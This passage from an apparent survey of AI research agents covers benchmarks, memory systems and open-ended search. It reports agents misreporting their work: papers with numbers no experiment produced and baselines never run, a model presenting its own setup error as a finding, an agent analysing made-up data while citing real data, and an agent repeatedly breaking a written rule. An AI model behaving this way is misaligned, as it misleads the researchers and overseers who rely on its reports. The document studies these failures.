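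The Stanford Agentic Reviewer then scored the manuscripts, giving those by Claude Code, using Opus 4.6, an average of 5.45 out of 10. Papers accepted by the ICLR conference averaged 5.59, and rejected papers averaged 5.34. The agent's papers therefore looked about as good as typical human submissions, but the scores are weak evidence of quality because they differ by only a quarter of a point between accepted and rejected papers.

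In the next round, reviewers could also inspect the *artifacts*, meaning the code, logs and result files behind each paper. The scores fell for all three agents.

| Agent | Score, manuscript only | Score, with artifacts | Papers that don't match their artifacts | Papers with underpowered experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
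| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

The drop in scores can't be attributed to the artifacts alone, because the three coding agents did the artifact reviews themselves, under different guidelines. The columns on mismatches and underpowered experiments are better evidence. For each paper, two of the researchers compared the manuscript with the files. They found numbers that appeared in no output, baselines the agent had never run, and methods described in the text but absent from the code. Experiments counted as underpowered if they were too small to support their conclusions, for instance because they used a single small dataset. Zhang and colleagues judge that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a top conference.

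With faster chips, Codex's average score in the eight fields that need graphics processors fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The researchers conclude that the agent's design of experiments, rather than computing power, limited its performance.

The agents' choice of questions varied more than one would expect from people given the same instructions. Codex wrote empirical studies 87% of the time, often with a question as the title. Kimi Code proposed a new method in 79% of its papers and often gave it an acronym. Claude Code divided its papers almost evenly between the two types. All three wrote their experiments almost entirely in Python, even in operating-system design, where researchers would more naturally use C or C++. The agents were free to choose, but they seem to have followed their own habits as much as the needs of the field. The AI reviewers who saw the artifacts also rated each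 paper's novelty and significance, and Claude Code scored highest on both. Zhang and colleagues left those ratings to the AI reviewers and focused their human audit on whether the papers were honest, because people can check that objectively.

The shadow evaluations found much less fabrication. They used a newer Claude model, a more elaborate scaffold and explicit instructions to check subagents' work, and any of these could explain the difference.

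### Short tasks that call for judgement

For *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), researchers wrote 82 tasks that a human research intern should find easy but an agent might get wrong. A fixed test program decides whether the agent has passed. Agents finish almost all of the tasks in under ten minutes, which rules out the confusion built up over days that might explain poor judgement in a six-day project.

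The tasks fall into four levels of independence. In adaptation tasks (32%), the agent follows an established procedure. In integration tasks (28%), it must combine several tools or components. In innovation tasks (27%), it must contribute something of its own, such as identifying a promising direction. In open-ended tasks (13%, or about 11 tasks), it must define a problem for itself.

Wang and colleagues group their main results by the skill each task requires rather than by level, so the scores don't show whether success falls as tasks become more open. The best combination of model and scaffold, Claude Opus 4.7 in the simple Mini-SWE-Agent, passed 68.3% overall.

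| Skill | Example | Success of the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| Context | telling a real advance from work that merely pleases reviewers | 64.7% |
| Mindset | recognising that a direction is a dead end | 76.9% |
| Interaction | using research tools and working with people | 76.2% |
| Hands-on | writing code and processing data | 57.1% |

This combination did better on mindset than on hands-on work, the reverse of what happened in the shadow evaluations. But the groups are small. The percentages fit 13 mindset tasks and 14 hands-on tasks, so one task moves a score by about seven points. A mindset task with a test program also has a right answer that its author knew in advance, so even the tasks that Wang and colleagues call open-ended are bounded in this sense. Recognising a dead end that somebody has prepared is easier than deciding, partway through a project, whether one has reached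 a dead end.

Agents can miss details that a person would find suspicious at a glance. In one ten-minute task, they reviewed a manuscript with fabricated data, in which the last decimal digits of all the results were identical. Only Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code noticed. Every other combination of model and scaffold, including Opus 4.7 in Hermes Agent, overlooked the pattern and criticised minor flaws instead.

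### Planning projects at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work. In an earlier trial, the researcher Anson Ho picked three of his own tasks, and the agents failed all three. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger set of tasks, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Reviewers apply the same standards to the AI's work as to an employee's.

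Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the items on the marking scheme. Their work on every task would still have been sent back for revision or failed outright. The score does not measure time saved, because the items an agent meets may be the easy ones.

In research planning, the models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, the units of text a model produces, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities rather than a mistake in its own setup.

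Opus 4.8, the model in the shadow evaluations, already has stronger successors, and Astra is much newer. Yet Astra made a similar mistake to the TabPFN agent, as both got a negative result from a poor experiment and treated it as a discovery. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that requires judgement. They also had to remove one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

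### Four possible causes of the gap

| Test | Who chose the question | What decided success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, training code | people | running time | about 52 times faster |
| Anthropic, weak supervision | people | share of a performance gap | 97%, against 23% for two people |
| Epoch AI, Erdős problems | people | a correct solution | 2 of 68 |
| Wang and colleagues | people | test programs | 68.3% at best |
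| Hong and colleagues | people | a marking scheme for staff | 65% of items at best |
| Kirgis and colleagues | people | the authors of the original papers | both papers rejected |
| Zhang and colleagues | agents, within a field | AI reviewers and a human audit | none of 117 at top-conference standard |

Fixed and open tasks have very different standards of success. Any speedup in code counts as progress, while a paper has to meet a standard that most human submissions to top conferences miss. The gap in performance would look smaller if agents had to produce a publishable optimisation on fixed tasks, or if any new finding counted on open ones. Both shadow papers contained small findings that interested the reviewers. But the logs also show that the agents made errors that would count as errors under any standard, so the difference in standards doesn't fully explain the gap.

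Agents failed in the shadow evaluations even though they were given good questions, so having to choose what to study doesn't explain those failures. Suggesting a direction seems to be one of their better skills, since both Epoch AI's staff and the researchers whose papers were shadowed liked what the agents proposed first. This fits the comparison by Zhong and colleagues, in which agents had more trouble with concrete approaches than with directions. These results don't show that agents can set a research agenda. Experts find a direction promising partly because it resembles what they would do themselves, and in these tests people had already decided that the subject deserved attention.

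Agents did best where a program could score each attempt. This is probably the most important difference between the tasks, but a score isn't always enough. Kirgis and colleagues mention an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and kept notes on what they had learned, but did not improve. The agents in the shadow evaluations also got feedback, from a referee who repeatedly told them that the paper wasn't good enough and why. An agent can compare running times to decide which of two programs to keep, but when a referee calls the traits in its study hand-picked, it still has to work out which traits to study instead. The agents went wrong at that step.

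The referee's verdicts may also have been less informative than they look. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that because it rejected every draft and both papers were bad, nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.

Long work is neither necessary nor sufficient for failure. The shadow agents made their worst decisions early, within 5 hours in one case and 14 in the other, and Wang and colleagues found similar lapses in tasks that took minutes. Anthropic's agents recovered 97% of the gap on what Kirgis and colleagues classify as a long task with a score. Length does make some things harder, such as keeping to a page limit set days earlier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeed at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The estimates differed more by kind of task, with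 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

Two-thirds of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed thought the scaffold might explain a failed run. The team therefore repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. Whenever this agent stopped early, the software sent it a review and restarted it.

This time the agent spent its full $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. It improved on the first run by finding a real dataset in which the data had shifted, but its experiments were still too small, and it again ended with a negative result and no new method. A better scaffold can evidently stop an agent from quitting early, but this one did not get the agent to use the extra effort well. The evidence is thin,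 since this was one run on one question and the team had spent less time refining the scaffold.

### Tests that could separate the causes

The tests so far differ in too many ways at once to show how much any one cause matters. A controlled test would change one cause and keep the rest the same.

Wang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the scaffold. With Claude Opus 4.7, the success rate was 62.2% in Claude Code, 64.6% in Hermes Agent and 68.3% in Mini-SWE-Agent. With Mini-SWE-Agent, it ranged from 56.4% to 68.3% across five models. Changing the scaffold therefore shifted the success rate by up to about 6 points and changing the model by up to about 12, at least on short tasks. The TabPFN repeat could not separate the two effects because it changed both the model and the scaffold.

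The role of the evaluator would be fairly easy to test with existing materials. In ResearchGym, a benchmark listed by Kirgis and colleagues, agents try to develop new methods for the problems of five recent papers. They get the data and the code that scores a solution, but not the papers' methods. A shadow evaluation could similarly give one group of agents a question and a scoring program, and another group only the question, with the same authors reviewing both sets of papers. Much better papers from the first group would suggest that the agents' main weakness is judging their own results; otherwise, the weakness would be elsewhere, perhaps in designing experiments.

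ResearchArena could test the effect of letting agents choose their own research questions. Half of the agents would pick a question within a field, as they do now, and half would receive one from an expert in that field. Reviewers would not know which group produced each paper. Someone would also need to rate the questions before any results came in, because a dull question can still lead to a well-executed paper.

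The laboratory whose language model lost its arithmetic ability could combine all of this in one experiment. It could ask for a recipe that preserves arithmetic, for an explanation of why the ability was lost, or for any worthwhile project on small models. Trying each request with two time limits and two scaffolds would make 12 conditions. Running each condition five times would take 60 runs and, at the $3,000 allowance per run from the shadow evaluations, cost up to $180,000 for the models alone, excluding graphics processors. Reviewers may be harder to find than the money, because an expert could need days to judge each paper properly.

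## Experiments on knowledge that lasts between projects

Controlled tests usually start each agent without knowledge from earlier projects and discard what it learned at the end. An agent that sets a research agenda has to carry its results and failures from one project to the next, and Chen's survey lists accumulating knowledge in this way among the most critical barriers to L5, its highest level of autonomy.

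Recording a failure does not always stop an agent from repeating it. In Amazon's book project, training one model for 100 passes through the data made it fit its training examples too closely. The instruction file included a rule against testing that setting again, but the agent tested it at least six times over several runs. According to Chandran and colleagues, it justified such repeats by claiming that the context was different. That is sometimes a good reason, since a setting that fails on a small dataset may work on a large one, so an agent also has to remember why something failed.

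### Four places to keep knowledge

| Place | How knowledge gets in | How the agent gets it back | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window (the text a model can process at once) | the session's text accumulates there | the model reads it at every step | add a correction or start a new session |
| External notes or databases | the agent or scaffold saves a summary | a search copies matching entries into the context | edit or delete the entry |
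| Skill library | the agent saves code or a procedure that worked | the agent looks up the skill and runs it | rewrite the skill and test it again |
| The model's weights | engineers train the model on past work | no lookup, because training changes how the model responds | train again or restore an earlier copy |

Suppose the laboratory's agent discovers that mixing old arithmetic problems into the new training data preserves a model's ability to do arithmetic. The session's transcript already records the discovery. The agent could also save it as a note, or save the script that mixes the data as a skill. Engineers could also train the agent's own model on records of the project, but that model might then lose other abilities, as the laboratory's small model lost its arithmetic during further training.

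A note can hold advice as well as findings. *NanoResearch* (2026), which describes a system that develops skills and memory together, includes a note with the warning that reviewers will ask whether a proposed module causes the improvement. When the system retrieves this note, it should plan experiments with the module removed or simplified, which makes for a better experiment whatever the research question.

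### Kosmos

Kosmos keeps its findings in a structured record that its developers call a world model. According to Edison Scientific's *Announcing Kosmos*, earlier systems could take only a limited number of steps because language models have finite context.

A scientist gives Kosmos a research objective and a dataset. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe what follows as a repeated cycle:

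1. Kosmos launches up to ten tasks in parallel. Each goes to an agent that either analyses the data or searches the literature.
2. It adds summaries of the results to the world model.
3. It queries the world model and proposes the tasks for the next cycle.

Kosmos's agents can build on each other's findings without reading each other's full transcripts. When Kosmos judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports, citing a paper or the underlying code for every statement. A run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, it includes 166 data-analysis tasks, which produce 42,000 lines of code, and 36 literature searches, which cover 1,500 papers.

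Outside scientists checked 102 statements from three reports. The published percentages imply the counts in the last column.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The sample included only nineteen interpretations, but interpretations matter most for an agenda because the next project usually starts from what the last one seemed to mean. If errors were independent, a project that relied on two such interpretations would have both right only about a third of the time. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They did not check whether Kosmos had chosen the most promising analyses.

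Academic collaborators estimated, without timed comparisons, that a 20-cycle Kosmos run did about six months of their own work and that longer runs produced more valuable findings. In one study of brain proteins, the developers ran Kosmos for 35 cycles but found the account from cycle 8 more cohesive. They rewrote that account's titles and summaries by hand before Kosmos produced the final report.

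The seven discoveries in the paper came from different fields and kinds of data, so they don't test whether one project improves the next. The newer version might allow such a test. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) describes putting the world model into a persistent agent that can move to a new project within the same conversation and will "idly explore the papers and ideas it has". This is the developers' own description, and they report no measurements of what the idle exploration produces.

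### AgentRxiv

AgentRxiv is a preprint server for AI agents. A team of agents uploads a paper after each project, and later teams search the archive for papers close in meaning to their query. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) chose the research direction themselves. The agents had to improve the accuracy of the language model GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by changing how the model was prompted and made to reason. One team wrote 40 papers in sequence, reading five papers from the archive and five ordinary research papers before each one.

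| Condition | Best accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini without a new technique | 70.2% |
| One team, no access to its earlier papers | 73.8% |
| One team, with access | 78.2% |
| Three teams sharing an archive | 79.8% |

The team with access to earlier papers scored 4.4 percentage points higher than the team without it, solving 22 more problems. Each score is the best of many attempts on the same problems, so luck inflates it, but the team without access could benefit from luck too. The best-scoring technique also raised GPT-4o mini's score on medical licensing questions from 74.9% to 81.6%, which suggests that its benefit isn't limited to MATH-500. Three teams working in parallel reached 76.2% on MATH-500 after seven papers, while the single team needed 23, but they cost three times as much in total and finished only eight problems ahead.

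The agents used the archive to modify and combine earlier techniques. One paper proposed "Meta-Mirror Prompting" and a later one "Meta-Mirror Prompting 2". Schmidgall and Moor describe the better discoveries as mostly variations on existing methods.

The archive could also have passed on false results. Some papers contained numbers that the experiments had not produced, so Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before reporting any accuracy. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes a separate test of Agent Laboratory, the software that AgentRxiv's teams run on. In that test, the software sometimes seemed to analyse datasets it had made up, although its report named the original data.

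### Switching memory on and off

AgentRxiv's agents worked towards a single target. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experience carries over to new tasks. Five agents worked through nine series of three to five related machine-learning tasks, with 30 minutes for each task. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files throughout a series, while another started every task afresh. The tasks in a series shared useful structure, such as seasonal patterns in energy data, but an agent couldn't simply resubmit its last solution.

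The researchers measured the quality of the final solution and also how early good solutions appeared. If r(t) is the best score so far at time t, and B is the time allowed, the search score is:

U = (1/B) ∫₀ᴮ r(t) dt

An agent that reaches a score of 80 after 5 minutes and stays there gets a search score of 67. One that takes 15 minutes to reach 80 gets a search score of 40, although both finish with the same solution.

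| Agent | Effect of memory on search score | Effect on final score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Memory helped the agents mainly early in a task. A quarter of the way through, agents with memory led by 24 points on average, but by the deadline the lead was 1.2. Kimi K3 reached its first working solution nine minutes sooner with memory. When Qin and colleagues adjusted for the timing and quality of the first solution, the remaining effect of memory on search was negative for every agent. They therefore found no sign that experience made the agents better at improving a solution once they had one.

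Most of these comparisons rest on one pair of runs each. In three repeats with GPT-5.6 Sol, the effect on search varied by up to 7.1 points, more than that agent's average gain, so the smaller gains may be noise. The tasks were also very short. In a separate test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the benefit to search and final scores shrank as the time limit rose from 15 minutes to an hour. Knowledge from earlier projects might still help more in a project that takes months.

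To test whether the content of the memories mattered, the researchers started every task in a fresh session and let agents pass on only "insight cards". Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it, the agent's confidence, and the conditions under which it might fail. Some agents received cards from earlier tasks in the same series, some from an unrelated series, and some none. For three of the four models reported, relevant cards improved the first solution by 2.6 to 5.9 points over unrelated cards but slowed the search. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as relevant ones did. Perhaps any set of cards reminds an agent of good working habits, though this test used only one series of tasks.

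Memory can make a larger difference within a single long task. The system in *LabBook* (2026) rewrites a short set of notes after each round and can look up exact programs and results in a full log. On one geometry problem, it scored 0.945 after 30 rounds. It scored about 0.633 without access to the log and 0.887 without lasting notes. With the entire history in its context, it scored 0.889. Across all nine tasks, including the entire history cost more than twice as much and did not improve results. The notes were most useful when the system used them to find the original evidence.

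### How stored errors spread

An agent that saves all its work also saves its mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that, in driving tasks, an agent that saved every run fell steadily further behind one with error-free memory. An agent that was strict about what it saved did worse at first but had caught up after roughly 2,000 runs.

In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers distorted facts in an agent's memory of a conversation, and its failure rate rose by 43 percentage points. Four-fifths of the distortions remained at the end, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted entry. The failure rate rose by 68 points when nothing else in memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 when other evidence did. An agent that discards its raw results after summarising them would lose the protection that other evidence gives.

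Deleting the bad entry may not undo the damage. An agent that summarises its work can copy an old error into a new summary, and *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that the new entry survives when someone deletes the original. Suppose the laboratory's agent wrongly records that training erased the arithmetic skill, then saves a rule against trying to recover erased skills, and later a plan based on that rule. To repair this, the laboratory would need a record of which entries depend on which. In the tests in *StateWise* (2026), removing a corrupted record reduced harm but left the agent without information it needed to finish the task.

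Findings also go out of date. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) had agents answer questions about an unfamiliar database, then renamed its tables and changed its formats halfway through. Leading systems often held on to early, incorrect beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Regularly consolidating memory can also do harm. In an experiment cited in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), a model's written memory helped at first but, after repeated consolidation, became worse than having none. These studies mostly concern conversations and everyday tasks. The problem could be worse in research, where it may be years before anyone knows the right answer.

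### Whether past results change the questions

Kosmos chooses new tasks based on earlier findings, and AgentRxiv's teams chose new techniques. People had fixed the objective in both cases, so memory changed only the subgoals.

*EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a system that records promising and failed research directions after each project. When a user sets a new goal, the system retrieves the most similar records, generates ideas, compares them in a tournament and develops the winner. Without this memory, its ideas were less novel and less feasible. Past results therefore influenced what the system proposed to study, but the user still set the goal.

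EvoScientist's definition of failure is also risky. A direction counts as failed if the system cannot produce working code for it within the budget, or if a language model judges that the method failed, for instance because it did worse than existing methods. The agents in the shadow evaluations dropped ideas after small, inconclusive tests. A memory that stored such verdicts could steer later projects away from good ideas that were badly tested.

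In the Amazon project, the agent changed its question unprompted once, when it designed the fallback that extended coverage of the catalogue. It did this during an experiment on something else, and nobody had made coverage a target. But it noticed the missing books because its instructions included statistics about the data, so this is weak evidence that accumulated results led to the change. The larger changes of direction came from a separate critic agent or from people.

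None of these studies shows an agent's accumulated results changing its research agenda. A test could give copies of an agent the same field and budget but different archives of past results. If one archive contained strong evidence that training had only hidden the arithmetic skill, the copy with that archive should stop studying how training erases skills. A copy with an unrelated archive would show how much the choice of question varies without that evidence.

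### Notes or weights

Some of the evidence favours longer contexts and better notes. Asawa and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement each system gained from experience. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% when it kept the whole conversation in its context and 18.2% when it maintained a notepad. ACE, a more elaborate memory system, gained 8.6% at the highest cost of any system tested. *LabBook* got better results from selective notes than from a full history, so the best method seems to depend on the task. With both methods, people can read what the agent has stored, and models with larger contexts could hold more of it.

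One argument for changing the weights is that agents can have the right information and still not use it. Amazon's agent had a written ban in its instructions and didn't follow it. In three memory systems tested in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61–62% of errors came after the agent had already retrieved the relevant memory, so a longer context would not have fixed them. Human researchers also learn things they would struggle to write down, such as how to recognise a result that looks too good, and training might teach a model similar habits. Training can instil some research judgement, as it did in the model that learned from citations to predict the impact of papers, but that model had far more examples than one agent's projects would supply.

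Neither Qin and colleagues nor Asawa and colleagues tested a system that updates its weights, so their results can't show that training would do better. Failures to use notes don't show it either, because a scaffold could have refused to launch any 100-pass run unless the agent explained what had changed since the last failure. Notes are the better place for findings, because a laboratory can trace and correct a mistaken note more easily than it can find what a model learned from the mistake. Training is more promising for habits of judgement, if engineers check whether the model has lost older skills.

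## Experiments on self-directed exploration

An agent that remembers all its earlier projects still has to decide what to investigate next. On a bounded problem, it can use the score to decide. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from a numerical reward, researchers have long looked for ways to do without an outside score. Their main idea is to compute a reward from the agent's own learning.

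### Rewards for curiosity

The agent keeps a model f that predicts its next observation from its current observation oₜ and its action aₜ. In the oldest definition of curiosity, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, the reward is the error in this prediction:

r = ‖oₜ₊₁ − f(oₜ, aₜ)‖²

An agent with this reward seeks out whatever it predicts badly, which may be something it has yet to learn or may be noise, such as static on a television screen. Researchers call this attraction to noise the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested it by putting a television in a virtual maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel. The agents learned far more slowly, although with enough time they sometimes reached the goal consistently.

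The first remedy, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), was to reward a fall in the error instead of the error itself. If L is the model's error and θ stands for its parameters, *learning progress* is:

r = L(θ_before) − L(θ_after)

Suppose the agent in the laboratory with the forgetful language model has run a batch of experiments on each of three topics.

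| Topic | Error before | Error after | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which random seed will give the best score (noise) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Whether the original model can add (mastered) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| How much arithmetic each learning rate destroys | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep testing random seeds, where its error is highest, while one rewarded for learning progress would study the learning rates. If the next batch reduced its error on learning rates only from 0.4 to 0.39, the reward would shrink to 0.01 and the agent would have reason to move on. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) describes learners that switch activities in this way. They choose partly at random, so they can still try new activities.

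An AI system can sometimes reach a goal fastest by pursuing other goals that it sets itself. In an experiment Oudeyer describes, a robot could move a ball only by pushing a joystick that controlled a toy crane. Random arm movements almost never moved the ball, so the robot would have learned almost nothing from a reward for moving it. The researchers let the robot set its own goals and practise the ones it was improving at fastest. It learned to move its hand, then the joystick, then the crane and, within hours, the ball. People had still supplied the objects and a way for the robot to perceive each one.

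Agents that seek learning progress explore less than some others when there is no noise to avoid. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, measured how much of a simulated car's range of positions and speeds different agents explored. Without noise, an agent using a form of prediction error covered 91% and their learning-progress agent covered 77%. When they added an action that produced random observations, coverage fell to 13% for the prediction-error agent and 67% for the learning-progress agent. A third method, which rewards disagreement among several models, covered 91% without noise and 61% with it. With five runs per method, the gap between 67% and 61% could be due to chance.

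Like Bayesian surprise, none of these rewards depends on whether a topic matters.

### Hughes and colleagues on open-endedness

Researchers use the word *open-ended* for a process that keeps producing interesting new things, as biological evolution and human technology seem to. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give the word a formal definition: a system is open-ended to an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. Imagine an observer who has seen everything the system produced up to time t and tries to predict what it will produce at a later time T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's loss, a measure of how bad the prediction is, and E its average over chance. The output is novel if something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

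for all t and T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is learnable if seeing more of the past always improves the prediction:

for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

A television showing static fails the first condition, because an observer soon learns the distribution of the dots and then has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails the second, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

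Hughes and colleagues illustrate the observer's role with a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse would find its designs new but couldn't learn from them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them both new and learnable. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft could understand them all but would find nothing new. A system can also be open-ended only for a while. AdA, an agent that practises on billions of possible tasks in a virtual world, stopped showing much that was new after about a month of training.

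Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness leaves the question of what is interesting to the loss function, which depends on the features the observer wants to predict. Suppose an agent publishes a long series of papers on small models. A reader who tries to predict every number in the results might find the series open-ended, while a reader who cares only whether a paper will change how people train models might stop finding anything new after the third. Researchers can therefore use the definition to test whether a system keeps surprising an observer, but the observer first has to decide which kinds of surprise matter. For AI research, Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers, and they also suggest building a stand-in for the human observer into the system.

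### Searching with an archive

AutoResearch keeps only its best training file, so it loses any change that makes the score worse now but could have led to something better. The agents in the shadow evaluations likewise dropped directions early and didn't return to them. An archive keeps such options available. In *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, Mouret and Clune (2015) describe a simple archive method called MAP-Elites. The laboratory could use it to search for fine-tuning recipes:

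1. A person chooses a measure of performance, such as the share of arithmetic ability a recipe preserves. The person also chooses a few features by which recipes may differ, such as training cost and the amount of old data.
2. The program divides the features into cells. With two levels of cost and two of old data, there are four.
3. It generates some random recipes, tests them and puts each in the cell that matches its features. If two recipes belong in the same cell, the better one stays.
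4. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes an altered copy of the recipe there.
5. It tests the copy and finds the matching cell. The copy goes in if the cell is empty or its occupant performs worse.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until the time or budget runs out.

Suppose a low-compute recipe with little old data preserves 70% of the arithmetic, and an altered copy with more old data preserves 55%. AutoResearch would discard the copy. MAP-Elites would keep it if no other low-compute recipe used that much old data, and altering it again might produce a recipe that preserves 80%. In early experiments, Mouret and Clune found that the best solution from MAP-Elites was often better than the best from methods that aimed only for the highest performance.

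The program never chooses what counts as different. MAP-Elites would discard a recipe that worked by an entirely new mechanism if a better recipe had the same cost and amount of old data.

### A language model as judge of interest

OMNI replaces hand-picked features with a language model's opinion. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, wanted to train game-playing agents that go on learning new skills, and worried that learning progress alone would let an agent spend forever rearranging cutlery. OMNI chooses the agent's next task as follows:

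1. It estimates learning progress on each task from recent changes in the agent's success rate. A falling rate also counts, so that the agent practises skills it is losing.
2. It gives tasks with more progress a higher weight.
3. A language model reads which tasks the agent already does well and predicts which others people would find interesting.
4. OMNI multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001.
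5. It turns the weights into probabilities and draws a task.

One test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones and 1,023 extremely hard ones. If the agent made equal progress on the interesting and boring tasks and none on the hard ones, learning progress alone would give the interesting tasks 15/105, or 14%, of the training. If the language model also labelled every task correctly, each boring task would be weighted by 0.001, and the interesting tasks' share would rise to 15/(15 + 90 × 0.001), or 99.4%. Across three virtual environments, including Crafter, agents trained with OMNI outperformed those trained with learning progress alone or on randomly chosen tasks.

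The researchers created the boring tasks by changing a number in the interesting ones, for example by asking for several pieces of wood instead of one. The language model therefore mainly had to recognise near-copies, which is much easier than ranking three serious research directions. It had learned what counts as interesting from human writing, so it served as the kind of stand-in observer that Hughes and colleagues propose.

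OMNI's agents chose tasks from a list in Crafter, but its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), writes new ones. A language model programs a task and its environment, and the system retrieves the most similar tasks from an archive. A model then judges whether the new task is different enough to keep. A research agent could check its project ideas against earlier ones in the same way.

### AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

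Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, applies archive search to computer programs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), its users describe the problem in words and supply a simple starting program and an evaluator that scores each attempt. AlphaEvolve then takes some of the better programs found so far and has language models alter them. It runs the results through the evaluator and adds the best to its database. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve can keep the database varied by using MAP-Elites or separate populations that evolve side by side.

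AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve was tried on 67 mathematical problems, matching the best known answer in most cases and improving on it in several. Other teams have built similar systems. One of these, the open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

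AlphaEvolve searches for programs, but people did a good deal of exploring themselves before it could produce valid solutions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards it needed. They often understood their own goal only after seeing early results.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) searches for better versions of itself. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help, but it tests changes instead of proving that they help. The system starts with an archive of one coding agent. In each round, it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy joins the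 archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying language models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, did not change, so the gains came from better tools and ways of working. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes. It also did worse when each version could build only on the last one, which is direct evidence that the archive helped.

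AlphaEvolve can write unexpected programs, and the Darwin Gödel Machine can add tools its designers never considered, but people set the evaluator for both in advance. Neither system can reject its benchmark as a poor measure or move computing time to a different problem. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on the assumption, specific to programming, that getting better at coding makes an agent better at improving its own code. A similar system for choosing research questions would need a benchmark that measures the quality of questions.

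Later versions give the system more control over how it searches. Zhang and colleagues had fixed the rules for choosing parents and managing the archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, that can also change its procedure for making changes. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This could keep an agent that scores poorly but has excellent descendants. An agent that can revise its search method still needs a standard for judging whether the revision helped.

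### How varied and how good generated ideas are

A research agent can't choose a direction that nobody has proposed, so the variety of its ideas limits its agenda. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) asked more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write research ideas and to review human and model ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers judged the model's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

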